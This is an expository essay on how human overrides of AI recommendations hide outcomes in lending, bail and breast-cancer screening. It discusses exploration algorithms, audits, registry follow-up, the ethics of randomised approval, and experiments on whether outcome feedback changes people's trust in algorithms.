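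These bounds assume that some fixed rule separates good from bad perfectly, which no rule does for loans. Raman and colleagues also allow for noisy outcomes, and prove that the number of mistakes beyond those of the best available rule still grows at about the rate of √*T*, apart from a logarithmic factor. The tasting may not need to be random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* presents the first widely applicable algorithm that explores without randomness, and proves that in the noise-free version any problem learnable with randomness is also learnable without it. That could matter to institutions that cannot be seen to make decisions at random.

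### Why a fixed cut-off can stay wrong

Most lenders lend to everyone whose predicted chance of repaying exceeds some cut-off, retrain on the results and repeat, without any exploration. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can go wrong, using real distributions of FICO credit scores. In its example, a new bank breaks even if 70 percent of its borrowers repay, but does not know how repayment varies with the score. It picks a starting cut-off, collects repayment data from applicants above it, fits a model, and from then on lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 70 percent.

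They repeated this for starting cut-offs between 500 and 800, sampling 10,000 scores each time. Even with samples this large, banks that started at 650 or higher ended up with practically useless rules. A lower starting cut-off could lead to nearly optimal decisions, but a new bank doesn't know how low it needs to be, and any firm cut-off leaves some people permanently untested.

Retraining a model may not improve it, because many learning methods change a model only when it makes errors on its training data. If a bank is so strict that all its borrowers repay, as the model predicted, there are no errors to learn from. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a bank in this position never reaches the best rule, even when that rule is itself a simple cut-off.

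Their remedy is to give every kind of applicant some chance of approval. One version, the semi-logistic rule, computes a score *s* for each applicant from the recorded features. It accepts everyone with a score of zero or more, and accepts the others with probability

1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

An applicant with a score of −1 has a 27 percent chance of getting a loan, one with −3 about 5 percent, and one with −5 less than 1 percent. The lender then weights each result by the inverse of that chance, as in the audit. No applicant the model would approve loses a loan under this rule, because the randomness only adds approvals among those it would reject.

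Kilbertus and colleagues also simulated parole decisions using records of criminal offenders from Broward County, Florida, with rearrest within two years as the outcome. Fixed cut-offs did slightly better at first, but after about 100 of the 200 rounds, the exploring rules were ahead even on total gains, which include the losses from exploring. The exploring rules also treated white and other offenders more alike. Kilbertus and colleagues took the recorded outcomes as the full truth, although they think the records probably have gaps of the same kind.

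### A threshold that tightens with experience

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) examines how long a lender should keep approving applicants when it is unsure whether they will repay. "Homogeneous" means that the applicants look alike to the lender and all have the same unknown chance of repaying, for example because they belong to one group that officers have always refused.

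Let *t*ᵢ be 1 if the lender accepts applicant *i* and 0 if not, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the applicant would repay. A repaid loan brings 1 − *c*, a default brings −*c*, and a refusal brings nothing, so lending is worthwhile only if the chance of repayment exceeds *c*. The lender wants to maximise

E[ Σ γⁱ *t*ᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *c*) ]

where γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later applicants count for a little less.

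The lender's knowledge comes down to two numbers: how many outcomes it has seen, *n*, and the share of them that were repayments, *p̂*. (A prior belief enters as a few imaginary outcomes.) The best achievable value *V* from that point on satisfies

*V*(*n*, *p̂*) = max{ *p̂* − *c* + γ[ *p̂* · *V*(after a repayment) + (1 − *p̂*) · *V*(after a default) ], 0 }

The first part, *p̂* − *c*, is the expected gain from the next loan. The part in square brackets is what the lender can expect to earn later, given what it learns from that loan. If the whole expression is positive, the lender should accept the next applicant, and otherwise it should stop. A loan with a negative expected gain can therefore be worth making for the information.

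Suppose *c* = 0.7, γ = 0.99, and two of the three outcomes so far were repayments. The next loan loses 0.033 on average, but it has a two-thirds chance of being repaid. If it is, the estimated repayment rate rises to 75 percent, and lending to everyone from then on is worth 0.05/0.01 = 5. Even simply making one more loan and giving up after a default is worth about 3.3, so the lender should go ahead. If 200 of 300 borrowers had repaid instead, the estimate would still be 67 percent, but the lender should stop, because it would take 34 repayments in a row to raise the estimate above 70 percent.

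Wei proves that, in general, the lowest estimate at which the lender should still accept rises as outcomes accumulate and approaches *c* from below. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends the rule to applicants with different features. If only a few combinations of features are possible, the lender runs a separate copy of the rule for each one. Otherwise, a statistical model supplies the estimate and a measure of how much evidence supports it. In experiments with a limited number of combinations, the extended rule consistently outperformed the alternatives.

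Under this rule, a lender that stops lending to a group sees no more outcomes from it, so its estimate for that group never changes again. A group of reliable borrowers whose first few members happen to default can permanently lose access to credit, as in the hot stove effect, even though the lender is doing the best it can by its own objective. This happens because the lender discounts the future. Wei shows that a lender who cares equally about all future applicants should never shut a group out completely. People who apply early also face a more lenient standard than equally reliable people who apply later, which Wei calls "sequence unfairness".

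All these rules assume that the algorithm's decision is final. When a person can override it, an exploratory recommendation may produce no outcome to learn from, and Bao and colleagues found that users seem less willing to follow an algorithm that explores more than they do. *Effective Dimension in Bandit Problems under Censorship* (Guinet, Amin and Jaillet, 2023) analyses systems that get feedback only when someone adopts their advice. If feedback on an option arrives with probability *p*, learning about that option is about as hard as learning about 1/*p* options with complete feedback. If loan officers approve only one in four of an algorithm's exploratory loans, it would need roughly four times as many recommendations to learn the same amount. The real situation is probably worse, because the analysis assumes that feedback on a given option goes missing at random, while officers choose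 which recommendations to block.

### Checks that leave the decision alone

When a doctor declines a biopsy that an AI recommended, the patient already has the disease or doesn't. A hospital can check for the disease without reversing the decision, for instance by offering a random share of these patients a second scan that is less invasive than a biopsy.

Second checks can find cancers that routine screening misses. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* covers 10,889 women screened in Aberdeen in 2023. Routine screening found 106 cancers, and AI support led to the diagnosis of 11 more. However, checking only the patients an AI flags cannot find the cancers that both the doctor and the AI missed.

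The second test can also be wrong, and it may well miss the same small or hidden tumours as the first. Even a full hospital assessment can be wrong. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis in women*, a Dutch study, looked for women whom a hospital had wrongly cleared after a suspicious mammogram, and whose lesion was diagnosed only at a later screening round, at least two years on. A hospital that treated the first all-clear as correct would have recorded the suspicion as a false alarm.

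If nobody made the loan, no later test can show whether the applicant would have repaid it. The lender can still ask other officers to review the file, ideally without telling them what the first officer or the AI decided. This can expose plain errors, such as a misread income, and show whether colleagues would have made the same decision. But if experienced officers share a mistaken view of a type of applicant, a panel of them will repeat the mistake.

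Even a few true answers can be much more useful than many opinions. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) studies an algorithm that learns from evaluators who are honest on most topics but biased on some. If most evaluators are biased on the same topic, no way of combining their opinions can reveal the bias, because the opinions would look the same if the honest minority and the biased majority swapped places. Occasional audits against the truth are enough to distinguish the two groups, and in simulations the method recovered the right answers even when 80 percent of the evaluators were adversarial.

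The choice of cases to audit also matters. The time it takes to detect a bias is inversely proportional to the audit rate multiplied by the share of cases the bias affects. If a hospital audits 2 percent of all its cases and doctors' judgement is off in 5 percent of them, only one case in 1,000 is both audited and relevant. Auditing only overrides finds relevant cases much sooner, but it reveals nothing about mistakes that doctors and the AI share.

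### Waiting for later records

In breast screening, the missing outcome often emerges without any extra test, because an undetected cancer eventually causes symptoms or shows up in a later round. If the AI flagged a woman but the radiologists did not recall her, a cancer registry may therefore record her outcome within a few years. There can be many such women. In *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, an Australian study, 798 women received the AI's highest risk score, and the radiologists recalled only about 265 of them.

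Norway is a good place for this kind of follow-up. Its law has required doctors to report cancers since 1953, and the national registry is 98.8 percent complete for breast cancer, according to *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection*. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* builds on a study of 305 Norwegian interval cancers, which are cancers found between a negative screening and the next round. An AI system later scored the original mammograms and gave 122 of them its highest risk score. Radiologists then reviewed 120 of these and compared the AI's markings with where the cancer had appeared.

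| Finding on review | Cancers |
|---|---|
| AI marked the right place, and radiologists judged the cancer missed | 13 |
| Right place, with significant minimal signs | 12 |
| Right place, with minimal but non-specific signs | 31 |
| Right place, but radiologists judged the mammogram truly negative | 37 |
| Not correctly located by the AI | 27 |

If every later cancer counted as a correct warning, the AI would have 120. It marked the right location in 93 of these, and the radiologists had clearly missed 13 of those 93. A registry records that a cancer appeared, but not whether the original decision was wrong at the time. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) shows the same difficulty in Switzerland, where radiologists found nothing abnormal on the earlier mammograms for 82 of 119 interval cancers.

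Researchers also can't measure false alarms from interval cancers alone. They have to follow everyone with a negative result. RSNA's *AI Identifies Interval Breast Cancer* describes a British study that followed 134,217 such women, of whom 524 developed an interval cancer. The researchers scored the negative mammograms with Mirai, a deep learning model that predicts breast cancer risk. The fifth of women with the highest scores accounted for 42.4 percent of the interval cancers, and the top 1 percent for 3.6 percent, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *AI Tool Shows Promise in Detecting Hard-to-Find Breast Cancers*.

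These figures imply about 222 interval cancers among the roughly 27,000 women in the top fifth, or 8 per 1,000, compared with 3 per 1,000 among the rest. The scores therefore contain information that the radiologists did not use. Yet if an AI had recommended recalling the whole top fifth and the radiologists had refused every time, more than 99 percent of those women would have reached the next screening without a cancer diagnosis. Even in the top 1 percent, only about 14 in 1,000 developed an interval cancer. The researchers computed the scores later, so these radiologists were not overriding an AI, and they might have recalled different women if they had seen the scores.

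Follow-up can also end too early. A slow-growing tumour may go undetected for years, and if follow-up ends before it is found, a correct warning is recorded as a false alarm. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* treats a high-scoring woman as cancer-free only after two further negative screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up. Waiting that long makes the recorded outcome more reliable, but the hospital may be using a different AI by then.

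For refused borrowers, the closest equivalent to a registry is the credit record. *How Costly is Noise?* showed that most rejected applicants have another loan that a lender can follow. But other lenders chose who received those loans, so the record is selective too. The refusal may also have changed the outcome. Someone who had to pay a much higher rate elsewhere might default because of that rate, which would make the officer's refusal look wise. *Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022) describes wider effects of this sort. A poor credit score can make it harder to rent a flat or get a job, which can lower the score further.

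A lender can test how much this matters by comparing the two sources. If the 28 audited borrowers repay at a much higher rate than similar refused applicants repay loans from other companies, outside credit records are a poor substitute. If the rates are close, the lender has some reason to use those records for the other 112 and to audit fewer people next time.

### The ethics of exploration

Organisations tend to overlook what they lose by turning away reliable people, because only the losses from trusting unreliable ones appear in their accounts. Knowles and colleagues argue that this imbalance is a moral problem as well as a statistical one. A borrower wrongly judged unreliable loses the loan and the chance to show that the judgement was mistaken. Repeated refusals can also make people resentful and discourage them from behaving reliably. On this view, decision-makers owe exploration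 to people they may have misjudged, and the data it produces are a side benefit.

They suggest widening the cut-off into a band of cases where the AI is most uncertain and deciding at random within it. This keeps the risk low, since cases near the cut-off are close calls, but it provides no information about applicants far below the cut-off. Another natural place to explore is cases where the officer refused an applicant the AI recommended. Approving a few of these applicants would still follow one of two serious assessments.

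One objection is that chance should not decide important matters, and that two people with the same file deserve the same answer. A lottery does treat them differently, but so does the luck of which officer reads the file, and a lottery at least gives everyone in the pool a known chance. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that exploration doesn't strictly require randomness, since a lender could approve every tenth refused applicant instead, but applicants who know the sequence could exploit it. The more serious objection is that exploration knowingly exposes people to harm to gain information. How much this matters depends on who is harmed.

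The case for random approval seems strong in lending when loans are modest. The lender bears most of the loss from defaults and is also the one that learns from the outcomes. Borrowers who default suffer too, because a default damages their credit standing, so a lender should not make loans that it expects to ruin people. But the applicants asked for the money, and in the 28-case audit about 24 of them would get a loan that they had been wrongly denied. The other 112 applicants are no worse off than before.

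Bail is harder because the people most at risk from a bad release are possible victims, who have no say. Kilbertus and colleagues consider releasing defendants by coin flip unethical, and think the use of chance in criminal justice needs a broader ethical debate. But jailing someone who would have returned to court also gravely harms a person who has not been convicted. Courts have less need to randomise releases, because researchers can already compare strict and lenient judges, and a court can randomise whether the judge sees the AI's advice, as Dane County did.

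In medicine, a patient picked at random for treatment may be worse off than one left alone, because a biopsy can cause bleeding or infection and a drug has side effects. Where a doctor and an AI disagree and nobody knows who is right, the accepted way to find out is a clinical trial with patients' informed consent. A drug trial has to assign some patients to treatment and others to none. To check an unconfirmed diagnosis, a hospital can often use a harmless second scan and a few years of follow-up instead, provided that the delay does not endanger the patients whom the AI was right about.

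## Showing users what their overrides cost or saved

Loan officers can learn from an audit of refused loans only if somebody shows them the results. In the ordinary repayment records, they see that borrowers repaid 42 of the 60 loans made against the AI's advice, but they see nothing about the 140 applicants the AI recommended and they refused. Counterfactual feedback gives users evidence about what would have happened if they had made the decision they rejected. A lender can provide it in several ways, but there is little direct evidence on whether it changes how much users trust the AI.

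### What to display

The easiest change is to list refused applicants as "outcome unknown", which needs no new data. A screen that lists only the loans with known results shows 42 good overrides and 18 bad ones. Adding the 140 unknown outcomes lets officers see that their 70 percent success rate covers less than a third of their overrides. This may help people who forget about the missing cases, as most of Esponda and Vespa's participants seem to have done. It may do little for an officer who assumes that each unknown outcome is a default avoided. To reveal this assumption, the lender could ask officers to record an applicant's chance of repaying each time they refuse one. If their estimates average 40 percent and 24 of 28 audited applicants repay, the officers have been far too pessimistic.

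The screen should also show overrides to approve separately from overrides to refuse. In the example, officers were right in 70 percent of their overrides to approve and 15 percent of their overrides to refuse. An officer who saw only the overall figure of 31.5 percent would not know which kind to reconsider.

For the refusals, the lender can show an estimate from an audit or a statistical model. An audited estimate uses real repayments but covers few cases, so it needs an interval. A modelled estimate costs less and can cover every refused applicant, but it depends on an assumption about how refused applicants differ from accepted ones, and the repayment records cannot confirm that assumption.

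Using the AI's own predictions as the estimate is even worse. The AI recommended every applicant in this group, so the screen would count nearly every refusal as a mistake. The officers would see the same predictions again, presented as evidence that the AI was right.

The lender could instead show only the AI's overall accuracy. A single figure was enough to stop Lu and Yin's participants from judging a model by how often it agreed with them. But an officer cannot work out from it how often the AI is right when they disagree. In the example, the AI is right in 68.5 percent of disagreements, against 84 percent in the visible records. If only 56 of the 140 refused applicants would have repaid, the AI would be right in 37 percent of disagreements, but the visible figure would still be 84 percent.

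### A panel for the loan officers

Suppose the lender earns $200 on a repaid loan and loses $800 on a default, so it breaks even when 80 percent of borrowers repay. After the audit of 28 refusals, the officers as a team could see this panel:

| Your decision | Cases | Results | How often you were right | Compared with following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lent against the AI's advice | 60 | 42 repaid, 18 defaulted | 70% (observed) | Lost $6,000 (observed) |
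| Declined although the AI recommended lending | 140 | 28 audited: 24 repaid, 4 defaulted; 112 outcome unknown | About 14%; plausible range 6% to 31% (estimated) | Lost about $8,000; plausible range from $16,000 saved to $20,000 lost (estimated) |
| Declined, as the AI advised | 240 | Outcome unknown | Unknown | No difference |

The first money figure is 42 × $200 − 18 × $800 = −$6,000. For the second row, the audit suggests that about 120 of the 140 refused applicants would have repaid and 20 would have defaulted. Refusing them all gave up $24,000 in earnings and avoided $16,000 in losses.

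The money column shows that the loans officers made against the AI's advice lost money overall. About 70 percent were repaid, but 80 percent had to be repaid to break even. The audit shows that most refused applicants would have repaid, but not whether refusing them lost money, because refusing saves money whenever more than 20 percent of the applicants would default.

Without the audit, the lender would know only that the result of the refusals was somewhere between a $112,000 saving and a $28,000 loss. To tell whether they saved or lost money, the lender would need a much larger audit. If the true repayment rate is 85 percent, it would take about 200 audited loans to distinguish it from the break-even rate of 80 percent. That is more than all the refusals in this batch, so the lender would have to combine several batches.

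### When people see every outcome

In many experiments, people see the result of every case, whatever they decide, so censoring cannot explain any distrust that appears there. The best-known example, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), found that seeing an algorithm make mistakes can make people use it less, even when it outperforms a human.

In the first of their five studies, 361 people forecast how well business school students had performed, based on the students' applications. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results, a second saw a statistical model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. The later studies varied the bonus scheme, the task or the human forecaster.

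The model was more accurate on average in every study. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83 percent saw the model do better. Yet in all four studies that varied what participants saw, those who had seen the model's results chose it less often than those who had not. Among people who had seen the model do better, the drop was significant in three of the four studies.

Mistakes lowered participants' confidence in the model more than their confidence in themselves. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results and 2.63 among those who had seen both sets of results. Confidence in their own forecasts barely differed between the two groups, at 2.70 and 2.66.

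The feedback did make some beliefs more accurate. In one study, participants predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Those who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. Those who had seen both sets of forecasts expected 16, and the true figure was 6. But they were also less likely to choose the model, even though it was the better forecaster. A lender that starts showing outcomes might therefore disappoint officers who had expected the AI to be nearly perfect, even if it is better than they are.

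Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, found a change in the opposite direction. In each of 40 rounds, 143 students either predicted whether a share price would rise or fall, or let an algorithm do it. They knew the algorithm was right 70 percent of the time, and each correct forecast earned them 50 cents. After each round they saw what the price had done, how much they had earned, and how much they would have earned by always using the algorithm.

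Students used the algorithm for 25.2 percent of forecasts in the first five rounds and 51.1 percent in the last five. Most of the increase came in the first 20 rounds, after which use levelled off at about half. A student who always guessed could expect to earn €10 over the experiment, compared with €14 for one who always used the algorithm. Even with a running total of what their choices had cost, students rejected the better option about half the time. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so the rise could partly reflect practice or boredom with forecasting.

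Several differences could explain why use fell in one experiment and rose in the other. Filiz and colleagues' students knew from the start that the algorithm would be wrong in 30 percent of rounds, and they could try it once without committing to it. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants had to choose one forecaster for all ten students. Loan officers decide case by case, which is closer to the share-price task. But in another stock-forecasting experiment, reported in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao found that experienced participants relied on the algorithm less than inexperienced ones.

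A direct test of feedback needs a group that does not receive it. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) reports two such experiments, with 800 and 711 people. Participants estimated the chance that a couple who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some learned the true outcome after each couple. Some also saw an explanation of which facts mattered most to the AI, either in general or for that couple.

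Outcome feedback increased how far people moved towards the AI's estimate by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had smaller, unreliable effects. Feedback improved accuracy less than it increased reliance. The AI's estimates reduced people's errors by 14.6 percent with neither feedback nor explanations, and by 18.5 percent with feedback alone. The accuracy gain from feedback was significant in the first experiment but not the second.

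Reliance increased on average, but there were also short-term losses of trust. When participants with feedback learned that following the AI had made their estimate worse, they tended to follow it less on the next couple. A loan officer could react the same way to a single default among the audited loans, even if most of the other borrowers repaid.

People can learn a good deal about an AI's reliability when they see enough outcomes. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged over 50 trials whether an AI was right, based on its reported confidence. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned the answer after each trial. When the AI's confidence was a reasonable guide, participants' accuracy rose from 62 percent in the first ten trials to 86 percent in the last ten. Participants did about as well with an overconfident AI (55 to 87 percent) and an underconfident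 one (62 to 88 percent).

A fourth version of the AI reported high confidence when it was probably wrong and low confidence when it was probably right. Accuracy rose only from 42 to 69 percent, and 44 percent of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15 percent in each of the other conditions. Complete feedback does not always overcome a strong expectation. Participants were asked which colour of dot was more common, but the numbers were equal, so they had no useful judgement of their own to defend. Loan officers who believe they can recognise a bad borrower may find it harder to learn from feedback.

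### Learning the results of rejected advice

None of these experiments used outcomes that a user's override would have hidden. Searches of recent preprints found no experiment that gave people counterfactual feedback in a task where overrides hide outcomes, though one may exist elsewhere. *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, whose experiment gave no feedback, proposes comparing feedback on the true answer, on the AI's accuracy, and on both the AI's recommendation and the user's initial judgement. That comparison would help choose between feedback designs, but it would not by itself test what happens when a lender reveals outcomes that refusals had hidden.

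The closest evidence comes from a game in which players could always see how rejected advice would have turned out. In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), people played 50 rounds of rock–paper–scissors against a human opponent. In each round, 88 of the participants made a choice, received an algorithm's recommendation, and then kept or changed their choice. Consistently following the algorithm raised the chance of winning a round from 30.8 to 35.2 percent, but participants rejected about half of the recommendations that contradicted their choice.

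The next table shows how often they rejected contradicting advice, depending on what had happened in the round before.

| Previous round | Won | Drew | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | 15.5% | 27.5% | 37.1% |
| Rejected the advice | 79.0% | 79.4% | 58.0% |

The two rows differ partly because some people reject advice more often in general. Gill and colleagues therefore also compared each person's choices across rounds. The baseline was the rounds after someone had followed the advice and drawn.

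After rejecting advice and losing, participants were more likely than at baseline to reject it again if the advice would only have drawn, but not if it would have won. After rejecting advice and drawing, they were more likely to reject it again even if it would have won, with odds about 2.2 times those at baseline. Whether the rejected advice would have won or lost did not significantly change how likely they were to reject it again after a draw.

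If loan officers react like these players, telling them that a refused applicant would have repaid may have little effect. A refusal resembles a draw more than a loss, because the officer sees no loss that the AI could have prevented. The analogy is loose, since the algorithm offered only a small advantage and a human opponent can change tactics. The pattern also changed when participants played against an algorithm instead of a person.

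Players who rejected advice more often than average did worse than their opponents, while the others did better. Even though players saw both results, the two groups' rejection rates moved further apart during the game.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports another experiment, which measured participants' beliefs about the AI directly. Participants used a simulated assistant to check grammar, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. In each trial they saw the AI's answer and decided whether to use it. They then learned whether the answer was correct, even if they had rejected it, and reported how likely the AI was to be correct in future.

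*The Belief Update Gate* reanalyses 7,200 reports from 240 participants and finds that 67.3 percent did not change after feedback. Reports changed after 33 percent of rejected answers and 30 percent of accepted ones, so people did not ignore results just because they had rejected the advice. They were more likely to change a report when the result was further from what they had expected. When they did change one, they changed it by about as much as a standard statistical model of learning predicts.

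Some participants never changed a report in all 30 trials. Their feedback was about as surprising as everyone else's, but at the end of a task their estimates were off by an average of 29.5 percentage points, compared with 21.1 points for the others. They may have changed their beliefs without changing their reports, because people may round their answers or not bother to report small changes. Still, a lender cannot assume that an officer who has seen the panel now believes it.

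### Why restoring the outcomes may not restore use

Censoring is only one possible cause of distrust. De Véricourt and Gurkan's doctor would learn the truth about the AI if every patient's condition were revealed. The people in these experiments saw every outcome, and many still avoided a better algorithm. They judged its mistakes more harshly than their own, repeated earlier rejections, or reported the same beliefs after new evidence. Restoring missing outcomes would not remove these habits, and could encourage harsh judgment by revealing more of the AI's mistakes. In the loan example, a complete record of the 140 refusals would show that the AI was right in 119 cases and wrong in 21. An officer who gave each mistake six times the weight of a success would think less of the AI after seeing that record.

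The number of overrides would also be a poor measure of whether the panel works, because if the refusals were mostly right, accurate feedback should make officers more confident in them. A lender could instead show the panel to a random half of its officers, keep auditing refusals in both halves, and compare how many good borrowers each half turned away and how much each lost on defaults. Without audits in the half that does not see the panel, the lender could count overrides but not tell whether their quality had changed.

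### The risks of estimated feedback

People can easily start to treat an estimate as a fact as it passes through an organisation. The panel shows a plausible range from $16,000 saved to $20,000 lost, but a manager may repeat only that refusals cost $8,000. A modelled estimate for one applicant is even easier to misread. An applicant with a predicted repayment chance of 85 percent might still have defaulted, so the score does not prove that refusing them was a mistake. For the 112 refused applicants outside the audit, the screen should never display "would have repaid".

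Users will also judge the estimates by the results they can see. *Missing Pieces* (2024) studied gig drivers who used a tool that estimated their earnings. Their daily trust scores averaged 3.70 when they felt they had earned at least as much as the tool estimated, and 3.16 when they felt they had earned less. Drivers could compare each estimate with their own pay, but an officer cannot check a prediction about a loan that nobody made. The lender can use the audit to provide a check, by showing how many of the 28 borrowers the model expected to repay and that 24 did.

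Small numbers are a particular problem when the lender shows results for each officer. Suppose seven equally skilled officers each made 20 of the refusals, four of which were audited, and every refusal had a 15 percent chance of being right. Each officer would have a 52 percent chance of seeing all four borrowers repay, which looks like complete failure, and an 11 percent chance of seeing at least two default, which looks like fairly good judgement. The chance that at least one of the seven officers would see two or more defaults is about 56 percent. Even an officer whose four audited borrowers all repaid could have been right in almost half of their refusals. Results for the whole team, collected over several months, are safer, although none of the experiments above compared them with feedback on single cases.

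The panel can also pressure staff to comply with the AI. If managers use it to rank officers, a mistaken override goes on the officer's record, but an officer who makes a mistake by following the AI can blame it. Albright's findings on bail suggest that decision-makers already face milder consequences when they follow a recommendation. Officers might then stop overriding even when they have good reasons. If only 56 of the 140 refused applicants would have repaid, the refusals saved the lender 84 × $800 − 56 × $200 = $56,000. The lender would lose that saving if officers felt obliged to approve all 140.

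If officers always followed the AI, they would approve all 700 applicants it recommended, and the lender would see the 140 outcomes now missing from that group. But officers would no longer make the 60 loans against the AI's advice, so the lender couldn't learn from its own loans whether the AI's warnings are right unless it deliberately made some such loans to find out.
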